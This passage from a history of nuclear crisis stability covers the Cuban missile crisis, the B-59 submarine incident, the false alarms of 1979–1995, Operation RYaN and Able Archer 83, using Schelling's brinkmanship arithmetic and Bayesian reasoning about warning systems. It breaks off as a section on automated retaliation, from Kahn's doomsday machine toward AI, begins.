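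## The Cuban missile crisis, 1962

In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to send nuclear missiles secretly to Cuba, where Fidel Castro's revolutionary government had become a Soviet ally. An American U-2 photographed the launch sites on 14 October. President Kennedy and his advisers argued for a week about whether to bomb them. On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles, and on 28 October Khrushchev agreed.

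### What each side feared

On the evening of 22 October, before he knew what Kennedy would announce, Khrushchev told the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee, "we wanted to intimidate and restrain the USA vis-à-vis Cuba". The remark appears in the meeting notes, *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962), published by the Wilson Center Digital Archive. He had reason to fear an invasion. In April 1961 the CIA had landed a force of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, and after their defeat the United States began Operation Mongoose, a covert campaign against Castro. According to the National Security Archive, American files on Mongoose that began to come out in 1989 reinforced Soviet and Cuban claims that the threat of invasion had set off the crisis.

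In *Blundering on the brink*, Radchenko and Zubok (2023) reached a similar conclusion from newly released Soviet documents, but also found other motives. Khrushchev resented the American missiles in Turkey and Italy, and expected the Americans to put up with Soviet missiles nearby as he had put up with theirs. He also feared that losing Cuba would make him look inept in Moscow and help China challenge his leadership of the communist movement.

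The missiles would also have reduced the American lead that Gilpatric had announced the year before. By 27 October the Soviets had 24 medium-range launchers almost ready in Cuba. They already had 38 ICBM launchers, so this increased the number of land-based missiles they could aim at the United States by more than 60 percent. Notes of a Presidium discussion in May, also in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, describe the plan both as help for Cuba and as "an offensive policy", but they are too brief to show what Khrushchev meant by that phrase.

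In private, the Soviets talked of protecting Cuba, which is the kind of evidence Jervis wanted before calling a conflict a security dilemma. But Khrushchev made the danger much worse by hiding the missiles. Like Premier Kissov with his doomsday machine, he meant to install them first and announce them later. Once the Americans found them, the secrecy made it hard to believe that their purpose was defensive.

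Kennedy secretly taped many of his meetings, and the tapes are good evidence of what the Americans feared. On 16 October McNamara told the group that the Joint Chiefs thought the missiles changed the strategic balance substantially, but that he thought they changed it "not at all". Kennedy worried more about Berlin, where Khrushchev had been pressing the West since 1958. He told the Chiefs on 19 October that an attack on Cuba would give the Soviets an excuse to take the city. He had also warned publicly in September that he would not accept offensive missiles in Cuba, and he thought doing nothing would invite further challenges. Congressional elections were due in November, and the Soviet defence minister, Malinovsky, guessed at first that Kennedy's speech would be a "pre-election stunt".

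The Presidium's agenda for 22 October listed Cuba and Berlin together, but the notes mention no plan to move against Berlin. Kennedy's suspicion was reasonable, but these documents are stronger evidence of Khrushchev's fear for Cuba.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

A threat to start a nuclear war over Cuba was hard to believe, because the war would also have killed millions of people in the country that started it. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) had described an alternative, the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state creates a risk of war that neither side fully controls and lets the risk continue until its rival gives way. If one of two people in a boat says he will drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not believe him, but if he rocks the boat so that it may tip over, the other has a reason to row.

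Schelling describes the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, rather than a cliff edge where a person can stand safely and decide whether to jump. Someone on the slope may slip despite trying hard not to, and drag down the rival roped to him. Brinkmanship means deliberately stepping onto this slope. The risk is real because governments decide with poor evidence, delegate authority and misunderstand each other.

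Schelling worked out when such a threat pays. Suppose that getting its way is worth 1 to each side, giving way is worth 0, and war costs 19. If defying the threat brings a chance *r* of war, defiance is worth

(1 − *r*) − 19*r* = 1 − 20*r*,

so the threatened state should give way once *r* is above 5 percent. But war may also break out before it has time to comply. If that chance is *s*, the threat is worth 1 − 20*s* to the state that makes it, which means that *s* must be below 5 percent. The tactic therefore pays only if giving way removes enough of the risk, and quickly.

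Schelling also thought compelling a rival was harder than deterring one, because compelling usually means starting something dangerous and keeping it going. The blockade could deter new deliveries, since Soviet captains had to decide whether to challenge it. To get the missiles already in Cuba removed, Kennedy needed Khrushchev to believe that the danger would grow, and American preparations for an invasion helped convince him.

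### Events that neither leader ordered

The Soviet force in Cuba had short-range nuclear rockets and cruise missiles that it could use against an invading army. On 22 October the Presidium considered allowing their use if American troops landed. Malinovsky advised waiting, in case the order gave the Americans grounds to use nuclear weapons themselves. According to Radchenko and Zubok, the meeting ended by ordering the commander in Cuba not to use any nuclear weapons unless Moscow told him to. They doubt he had ever been authorized to use even the short-range ones.

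The National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) says Soviet warheads were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December and American intelligence never detected them. Advisers who favoured an invasion therefore did not know what the troops might face. But American ignorance also encouraged restraint. The Soviets kept the warheads for the medium-range missiles up to 300 miles from the launchers, and would have needed 14 to 24 hours to bring warheads and launchers together. Radchenko and Zubok think knowing this would have strengthened the case for an attack. Kennedy held back partly because nobody could promise him that bombing would destroy every missile.

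On the morning of 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without asking Moscow, killing the pilot. Malinovsky described this to Khrushchev as necessary to prevent more photographs, and seems not to have considered that it might lead to war. Kennedy's advisers had agreed a few days earlier that if a U-2 was shot down, the Air Force should destroy the missile site that fired, but Kennedy did not give the order.

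The same day, another U-2 got lost while sampling Arctic air for radioactivity and flew into Soviet airspace. MiGFlug's *The Nights the World Almost Ended* says Soviet fighters climbed after it and nuclear-armed American interceptors took off to meet it. The next day, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken such a plane for a nuclear bomber.

### The submarine B-59

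B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that left for Cuba on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo. American ships' logs record that destroyers tracked it on 27 October, dropped practice depth charges as a signal to surface, and saw it come up that evening. The Americans did not know about the torpedo. They had sent Moscow an explanation of the signal three days earlier, but the Soviet commanders later said that they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012). This is close to what Acemoglu and Wolitzky call a misunderstanding, because the Americans did not know that the crew might mistake their signal for an attack.

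Evidence about what happened on board comes from people who spoke decades later. The best-known account is from Vadim Orlov, who led B-59's radio-intercept team, in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. He said the batteries were nearly flat, men were fainting from the heat and bad air, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not contact Moscow. In Orlov's account, Savitsky ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, shouting that the war might already have started. He then consulted Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer, and decided to surface. Burr and Blanton (2002) report in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky had given such an order.

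One of those commanders, Ryurik Ketov, later gave a different version, in which Savitsky did call for the torpedo, but after surfacing. In the National Security Archive's (2022) summary of his account, American planes flew low over the submarine, shining searchlights and firing their guns, and Savitsky thought they were attacking. He called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

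Ketov was not on B-59. Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, two officers who were aboard, also recalled that Savitsky had asked for the torpedo, though neither was on the tower. Peace News, summarising a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy, says that both men also remembered an order given while the submarine was under water, so there may have been two scares.

Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident only once, in a 1997 talk. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he also placed the greatest danger after the submarine surfaced. He said that a captain could have instinctively dived and assumed he was at war, but that after a few moments "it became clear" the plane was firing past the boat. He did not mention the nuclear torpedo or claim any credit. He was angry that a newspaper had revealed the story, so he had a motive to play it down.

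In the popular version, three officers had to agree before firing, and Arkhipov alone refused. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) retells this version but warns that the details are controversial. Neither Orlov nor Ketov described a vote. Accounts also differ on who could authorise a launch. The captains reportedly had spoken instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if an attack holed the hull, but the officer in charge of the weapon on another of the submarines, B-130, said that firing it required permission from headquarters.

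Savitsky probably did call for the torpedo, and Arkhipov probably helped to calm him. Nobody can show that Savitsky would have fired it without Arkhipov there, or that a global war would have followed, though Burr and Blanton expect that the United States would have responded to a launch with nuclear weapons. They also report that Orlov worried less about an unauthorised launch than about an accident, because the men were exhausted and the machinery was failing.

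### The settlement

According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Khrushchev told the Presidium on 25 October that he was ready to dismantle the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. Two days later he also asked for the removal of the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey. This new demand confused Kennedy and prolonged the crisis. Messages between the two leaders could take hours to arrive, and partly because of these delays, both governments set up a hotline in 1963.

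That evening Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Kennedy offered a promise not to invade Cuba and said that the Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey. According to the National Security Archive, his conditions were that the removal from Turkey could not be an explicit exchange and that the United States would never acknowledge it publicly. The next day Khrushchev announced that he would remove his missiles from Cuba.

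The secrecy gave Americans the impression that Kennedy had won by firmness alone. In the early 1980s McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, were alarmed by what they saw as President Reagan's brinkmanship. They warned that the Soviets had backed down because of America's conventional strength in the Caribbean, not its nuclear superiority.

Shared risk helped produce the settlement. On 22 October Khrushchev was already worrying that an American attack and a Soviet response "could escalate into a large-scale war". Three days later he was willing to give up the missiles. The incidents of 27 October came after that, so they cannot explain his willingness, but they may explain why he settled so quickly. Radchenko and Zubok think the two U-2 incidents frightened him, as did a message from Castro asking him to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if the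 Americans invaded.

Neither leader knew what was happening aboard B-59, so the danger there put no pressure on them. Brinkmanship can work only through risks that the other side recognises. The danger at sea continued after Khrushchev's concession, as the US Navy forced two more submarines armed with nuclear torpedoes to surface on 30 and 31 October. In Schelling's arithmetic, these encounters added to *s*, the risk that remains even when the rival gives way.

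### Caution or luck

There is good evidence that fear of losing control made both leaders careful. Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike and did not retaliate after the U-2 was shot down. Khrushchev turned back ships that were still far from Cuba and forbade his commander to use nuclear weapons without orders. Robert Kennedy recalled that his brother was most worried during the discussion of signalling to Soviet submarines on 24 October. But the Navy kept using the depth charges as signals, and the president's caution did not help Savitsky understand them.

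Luck mattered most in places like B-59, where the leaders could not see what was happening. Radchenko and Zubok write that the difference between peace and catastrophe often comes down to "pure chance", though they also credit both leaders' prudence. Allison (2022) reports in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* that Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even, and argues that nothing historians have found since makes war look less likely. Spread evenly over the thirteen days from 16 to 28 October, those odds imply a risk of 3 to 5 percent a day. Kennedy's figure was a private guess, however, and a leader who believes the odds are that high will take more care.

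The peaceful outcome is weak evidence that the danger was small. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the chance of war was equally likely to be one in a hundred or one in three. After the peaceful outcome, they should still think there is about a 40 percent chance that the higher figure was right. Schelling made the same point in 1960, writing that surviving one round of Russian roulette is no reason to think the game is safe. Some Soviet officers drew a more optimistic conclusion from the crisis. The general who had commanded the missile division in Cuba, for example, wrote a report on how to send missiles abroad faster and hide them better next time.

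## False alarms and the war scare of 1983

In 1962, Kennedy and his advisers took a week to decide how to respond to the missiles in Cuba. By the late 1970s, a president warned of a Soviet missile attack would have had three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Satellites could detect missiles leaving Soviet territory 25 to 30 minutes before impact, but officers needed some of that time to check the warning, and missiles from a submarine off the coast would arrive much sooner. The Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* reports that during a false alarm about a submarine launch near Oregon, the White House aide William Odom wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

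Launch on warning means firing missiles on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead has landed. It saves missiles in silos from a first strike, but a faulty sensor could then start a nuclear war. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair argued that American war plans included a version of it from the late 1970s, and that this weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation of an attack.

The Soviet Union had similar plans. In interviews that the National Security Archive (2018) collected, a former General Staff analyst said the plan was to launch every silo-based missile while under attack. Planners aimed the missiles at airfields, ports and fuel supplies, because they assumed the American silos would already be empty. Another former officer said a launch order could reach every site in 13 seconds. The Soviets also built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system to retaliate if their leaders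 were dead.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian warning centre in Colorado, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon saw the same attack on their screens. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president was supposed to command a nuclear war, without him on board. Six minutes after the first alert, satellite data had not confirmed an attack.

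Software that simulated a Soviet attack had been running as a test and had somehow moved onto the live display, though newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

It is unclear how far up the government the alarm went. Officials told *The New York Times* that it had not seemed urgent enough to notify top leaders. But Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, wrote that Odom woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates may have attached the story to the wrong alarm, because his numbers do not match the 1,400 on the screens and Odom wrote of listening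 to an "eerie" warning conference on the night of 3 June 1980.

On that June night, a NORAD computer began sending messages in which twos had replaced some of the zeros. The messages showed 2 missiles launched from submarines, and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Officers held a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that would have brought in the president. The satellites and radars showed nothing unusual, so commanders called off the alert.

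NORAD kept the computer running to find the fault, and on 6 June it gave another false warning. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some bomber crews started their engines again, but this time there was no threat assessment conference. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again.

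The third alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite warning system only a year old reported incoming American missiles. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, describes it as a warning of a "mass launch", but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, later said the system had shown only five missiles. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with so few, and he reported a false alarm. The General Staff in Moscow accepted his judgement at once. The usual explanation is that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames.

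On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rise from the Norwegian coast and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. It was a research rocket for studying the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but nobody had told the radar crew. This alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, but within minutes the radar showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Relations with Washington were fairly good at the time, which probably made it easier to wait. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

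A false alarm in one country can also frighten the other. After the 1979 incident, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was most worried by press reports that nobody had told the top American leaders about the alarm. The Americans replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", wording that the State Department adviser Marshall Shulman thought gratuitously insulting. Shulman also wrote that such alarms were not rare and people had become complacent about them.

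Brown told Carter that there would be more false alarms but assured him that "human safeguards" would stop them. Reporters asked the Pentagon what would happen if Soviet officers saw American bombers preparing to take off and raised their own alert, much as Gromyko had imagined in 1958. An official said he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as America's.

### What an alarm is worth

How seriously an officer should take an alarm depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose a warning system almost always detects a real attack, and that in any given hour it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm. If *p* is the chance, before the alarm, of an attack in that hour, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real as

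*p* / (*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*)).

If *p* is one in a million, the probability that an alarm signals a real attack is about 0.1 percent, because a billion such hours would include about 1,000 real attacks and about a million false alarms. If *p* is one in a hundred, the probability is about 91 percent.

In 1979 and 1980, officers called off the alerts because other sensors showed nothing. The last column of the table shows the result when a second, independent system also detects nothing, assuming that system would miss 5 percent of real attacks.

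| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance after the alarm | Chance if a second system shows nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 34% |

In quiet times, the second system makes an attack look almost impossible, but in a severe crisis a government with the same equipment would still see a one in three chance that it was under attack. The good record of human safeguards in 1979 and 1980 is therefore weak evidence about how they would work when both sides expect war. The political scientist Scott Sagan criticized Brown's assurances on similar grounds, arguing that officials might have been more nervous if relations with Moscow had been worse or if the Soviets had been testing missiles that day.

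Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles also fits the rule. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, his alarm was much weaker evidence of an attack than a warning of hundreds would have been. Even someone who had put the chance of attack at one in a hundred before the alarm should have raised it only to about 9 percent, rather than 91.

### Operation RYaN

In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence tried to learn whether an attack was coming before any missile was launched. In March 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers in a secret speech "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy", including preparations for a nuclear strike. He repeated the instruction in May with Brezhnev present. The effort became known as Operation RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

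The Soviet Union's senior commanders had lived through Germany's surprise attack in 1941. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a CIA study, says this memory influenced the operation. New American weapons also looked suited to a first strike. The MX and Trident D-5 missiles, then in development, would be accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos, and the missile defence that President Reagan proposed in March 1983 might stop any missiles that survived. The United States was about to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Andropov thought they could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes. The United States said their range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to hit Moscow, but Soviet specialists estimated 2,500.

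The United States was also trying to make the Soviets nervous. American ships sailed close to Soviet waters and launched aircraft that flew towards the border before turning back at the last minute. A history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, says these actions "were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did".

It is unclear whether Andropov himself expected an attack. In July 1981 he told Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, that the United States was preparing for war but not willing to start one. He expected it to build up its forces until it could declare "checkmate" without fighting, though he added, "Maybe I am wrong." Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later wrote that Andropov was probably the only Soviet leader he had served who believed an attack could come at any moment.

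Andropov became the Soviet leader in November 1982. The following February, the KGB told its station chiefs abroad to watch for signs that the West had decided to attack and to report on some of them at least every two weeks. They had to find out where Western leaders would shelter, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. The list also included missile depots, where the KGB could have learned something useful. A later list included unusually full car parks at the White House, officials suddenly leaving dinner parties, museums packing up their collections and the mass slaughter of livestock.

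Even a sensible list of warning signs can produce many false alarms if it is long enough. In 1986 the Warsaw Pact's intelligence services settled on 292 indicators. If each had a 2 percent chance of appearing for innocent reasons in a given fortnight, about six would appear each fortnight on average. An analyst who did not know how often the indicators appeared in normal times could not tell whether six was a lot.

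Collecting these reports could also increase the fear that had led Moscow to request them. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, said that stations had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. Officers at his station ignored the requests until they saw that Moscow was serious. In the summer of 1983, they then sent reports that Gordievsky thought might have added to the hysteria. Officers in Moscow could take these reports as independent confirmation of their fears, although the London officers had written them only because Moscow had asked.

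The KGB was also building a computer model to compare Soviet and American power. According to *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015), the model weighed 40,000 military, political and economic factors and calculated that by 1984 Soviet power had fallen to 45 percent of American power. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990) says the model was meant to warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak that a "preemptive" attack might be justified. An attack prompted by the changing balance of power would have been preventive rather than preemptive.

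Probably no one would have started a war because of this number. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, called the project a "burdensome waste of time". Vadim Zagladin, a senior official in Moscow, said that American computers had mistaken geese for missiles and saw no reason to trust Soviet ones more.

### Able Archer 83

US-Soviet relations were very bad by the autumn of 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet officers had taken it for a spy plane. In October the United States invaded Grenada, a Caribbean island where communists had seized power. The first Pershing II missiles were due in late November, and Andropov was seriously ill.

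In early November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In the scenario, the Soviets invaded Western Europe and used chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes. A British report reprinted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exercise says that NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats that year. The staff also pretended to move their forces from normal readiness to general alert, whereas earlier exercises had begun at general alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

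The KGB's February instructions had warned that an attack might come "under the guise of maneuvers". Soviet planners had reason to take this seriously, since they had used exercises as cover for invading Czechoslovakia in 1968.

The advisory board, a panel of outsiders who advised the president on intelligence, interviewed more than 75 American and British officials and read hundreds of documents. It found that from 4 to 10 November the Soviet air forces had stopped all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters had carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Some aircraft were ready to take off within 30 minutes at any hour, and about a third of Soviet Air Force units took similar measures. The Soviets also flew more than 36 intelligence missions, far more than during earlier Able Archer exercises.

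The board concluded that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" that the exercise was cover for a real attack, but said the depth of their concern was hard to judge. It acknowledged that American intelligence had seen no large-scale mobilisation, but questioned whether the agencies would have detected one. Its best-known conclusion was that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger" in 1983.

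Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, learned part of this during the exercise. His 1989 account is in another State Department *Editorial Note*. On the morning of 5 November he read an NSA message saying that Soviet fighter-bomber units in East Germany had gone on alert three days earlier. Each regiment was to arm one squadron, for a total of at least 108 aircraft if the order applied everywhere. One squadron had asked to leave off its radar-jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts concluded that the crews were probably loading real weapons in a combination they had never carried before.

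General Billy Minter, who commanded the Air Force in Europe, asked whether he should raise the alert level of his forces. Perroots thought there was too little evidence and advised him to wait. In December Perroots saw a report that a Soviet air army had also made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He later wrote that he did not know what he would have advised if he had seen it in time. He also learned from Gordievsky's debriefing that analysts in Moscow expected a Western attack to begin from "State Orange", the alert level NATO was simulating when Minter asked his question.

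The advisory board called Perroots's decision not to raise the alert "fortuitous, if ill-informed". In Schelling's model of warning systems, mutual fear grows only if each side reacts to the other, and Perroots did not react. But he held back partly because he lacked information, and better intelligence that November might have changed his mind. Kennedy's advisers in 1962 similarly did not know how many nuclear weapons were in Cuba.

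### Was Moscow afraid?

The historian Simon Miles, who used archives in the former Eastern bloc, thinks there was no war scare among Soviet leaders. He argues that the story of a near-catastrophe depends too heavily on Gordievsky and on American guesses about what the Soviets thought.

Miles shows that RYaN was still largely a research project in the autumn of 1983. The KGB had given it to a research institute, where scientists were trying to build a computer system that could combine all the indicators. About a month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". But at the same meeting, he said that some officers abroad were already sending reports every two weeks.

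The Warsaw Pact also knew a great deal about the exercise. An East German military report described the script in advance and explained that the nuclear scenario did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Rainer Rupp, a Stasi spy at NATO headquarters, saw no preparations for war. According to a former General Staff officer, the Soviets listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order. Czechoslovak military intelligence gave Able Archer little more than a page in its report on that autumn's exercises.

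Soviet leaders' actions afterward are the most persuasive evidence. The Politburo, the party's top committee, had held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down. But its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters. On 24 November it decided not to shoot down any more foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a Politburo member, said the exercise never came to the Politburo's attention.

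Miles accepts that some Soviet air and missile units went on alert, but thinks they did so to show readiness during a NATO exercise. A missile officer recalled commanders telling crews that the danger was higher because of the national holiday on 7 November. Miles also says the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise scenario reached the use of nuclear weapons. Commanders who feared a real attack would not have ended it then. The advisory board put the end of the alert at about 11 November, when the exercise finished, and if that date is right, Miles loses one of his best arguments.

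The holiday only partly explains the Soviet response in 1983. NATO had also held Able Archer in the first week of November in 1981, yet the board considered the 1983 response unparalleled. Gordievsky is also not the only source for the story. He knew nothing about the air alert, which the Americans discovered by intercepting Soviet communications.

The National Security Archive has found other signs of fear on the Soviet side. Eight days after the exercise, Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov wrote in *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment for attack. A confidential General Staff journal repeated the warning in February 1984. Viktor Yesin, an officer in the Strategic Rocket Forces, recalled that his missiles went on "combat alert" and that headquarters received news of the exercise every six or eight hours. He believed Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov,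 the head of the General Staff, was in the central command bunker at the climax of the exercise.

Some of the denials Miles quotes are weaker than they look. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, Ogarkov's deputy in 1983, told an interviewer that he did not remember Able Archer, but he remembered Autumn Forge, the larger series of exercises that included it, as one of the most dangerous NATO held. The Politburo minutes may also be incomplete evidence, because Andropov governed largely from his hospital bed. Miles replies that Andropov's guards recalled no emergency visits, and that most of the people who would have been at his bedside later denied there was a war scare.

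The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The National Security Archive says there is no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent, and Miles agrees that the Soviets feared American superiority and that Andropov worried about war by miscalculation. Yesin took a position between them, saying that his colleagues knew it was an exercise but "couldn't fully eliminate the chance" of a nuclear strike. Soviet leaders probably did not expect an attack, but their commanders took precautions in case one came.

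Even a small increase in suspicion could have been dangerous if a warning system had failed that week. Suppose the exercise had raised an officer's estimate of the chance of attack from one in a million to one in a thousand. Before he considered the number of missiles, an alarm like Petrov's would have seemed about as likely to be real as false. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, asks how much "kindling" there was in 1983 and how powerful a "match" Able Archer was. He suggests that Able Archer may have been a poor test of whether the superpowers would stay calm in a real crisis, because it was an annual exercise the Soviets knew well, and that Petrov's alarm may be a better one.

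Miles thinks the alarm supports his case, because officers who expected an attack would have challenged Petrov's judgement. The inference is reasonable, but the officers may have distrusted a new satellite system. If they expected a false alarm one time in ten instead of one in a thousand, they could have dismissed the warning even if they feared war.

### Other motives

Much of the Soviet talk of war was propaganda meant to turn Western Europeans against the new missiles, and Ustinov's article could have served the same purpose. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". Fischer found that the Kremlin also used the scare for domestic political ends. CIA analysts later suggested that Andropov had exaggerated the threat to win the armed forces' support for his rise to power, and Gordievsky wondered whether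 RYaN was an internal political ploy.

In June 1984 the CIA's director, William Casey, sent Reagan a memo with more convincing evidence. The Soviets had stopped lending army trucks for the harvest, kept soldiers in service longer and converted tractor factories to make tanks. These measures were expensive and unpopular at home, which made them harder to dismiss as a bluff. They show that the Soviets were worried about war in general, but they are weak evidence of what anyone expected during one week in November 1983.

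The advisory board's main complaint was that analysts had settled on the propaganda explanation without considering the consequences of being wrong. It wanted them to estimate how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. Treating a frightened rival as a bluffer could lead to war, so the possibility that the Soviets were really afraid deserved attention even if it was not the most likely explanation. The board also criticised the assumption that Soviet leaders knew the United States would never attack, which was the failure of imagination Butterfield had described in 1951.

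### The missing documents

Much of the evidence is still secret. The State Department published Perroots's account in 2021. The CIA refused to release the original to the National Security Archive, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2024. The State Department then deleted 15 pages about Able Archer from its official history, including Perroots's account and the CIA's reply to him. The National Security Archive republished them in November 2025, together with a CIA study of Soviet plans for nuclear war. The study says that the Pershing II gave Moscow another reason to strike first if it thought NATO was about to use nuclear weapons. It says it is unclear how much of the war scare was real fear and how much Soviet officials had created for their own purposes.

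Other Western papers are also missing from the public record. In 2015 Britain was still withholding a report called *The Detection of Soviet Preparations for War Against NATO*, and the CIA says it cannot find a report based on KGB documents that Gordievsky supplied. Gordievsky also described an urgent telegram of 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, but nobody has found it in an archive. Miles thinks Gordievsky may have misread a message passing on rumours.

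Even if all the Western papers were released, they would mainly show what American and British officials saw and believed. The most useful documents are probably in Moscow. According to the intelligence report that Perroots saw in December, Marshal Pavel Kutakhov, the head of the Soviet Air Forces, ordered the alert. His order might give the reason for it, and unit logs would show whether it ended on 9 or 11 November. Records of what Ustinov and Ogarkov told Andropov that week would show whether the fear reached the top Soviet leadership.

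### What Reagan made of it

Reagan probably knew little about the Soviet alert. The State Department's historians found one mention of it in a daily intelligence digest on 10 November, but no sign that it reached him. On 18 November he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them nobody intended to attack. He and Secretary of State George Shultz had been discussing a private channel to Moscow. He did not mention Able Archer in the diary, and the historians could not establish what prompted the remark.

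In early 1984 Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders "really fear us" or it was all propaganda. When Reagan read Casey's memo that June, he called the events "really scary", according to Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser. McFarlane found it hard to believe that the Soviets could fear an American attack, because he knew how preposterous the idea was.

Torigian, drawing on a book by Miles, writes that Reagan sought a more stable relationship with Moscow partly because he believed there had been a Soviet war scare. If so, a mistaken belief about Soviet fear may have helped to end the Cold War. Fischer reports that the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, also used the scare to try to change Reagan's thinking. But McFarlane said in 1988 that the scare had not changed Reagan's policy. He said Reagan had always planned to build up American strength before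 negotiating, and that a conciliatory speech in January 1984 was part of that plan. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* quotes McFarlane as evidence against the near-catastrophe story, but he was describing what Reagan thought, and Reagan could have been wrong about Moscow.

Casey's memo came five months after the January speech, so it cannot have caused the change in tone. Reagan's diary shows that he was already thinking about Soviet fear in November, regardless of what McFarlane remembered five years later. The scare probably gave him another reason to make a change he had already been considering.

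## Automated retaliation, from the Soviet Perimeter system to AI

The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 ended harmlessly because officers doubted what their instruments showed. Automatic retaliation would remove that safeguard, but strategists have had a serious reason to consider it. An enemy might hope that the survivors of an attack would not retaliate, since firing missiles would not bring back their cities. A machine that retaliates regardless of what the survivors want would take away that hope.

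### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn described a doomsday machine in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), a few years before one appeared in *Dr. Strangelove*. His hypothetical device would be buried deep underground and could kill everyone on Earth. Sensors across the United States would send data to a computer, which would set off the device if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country.

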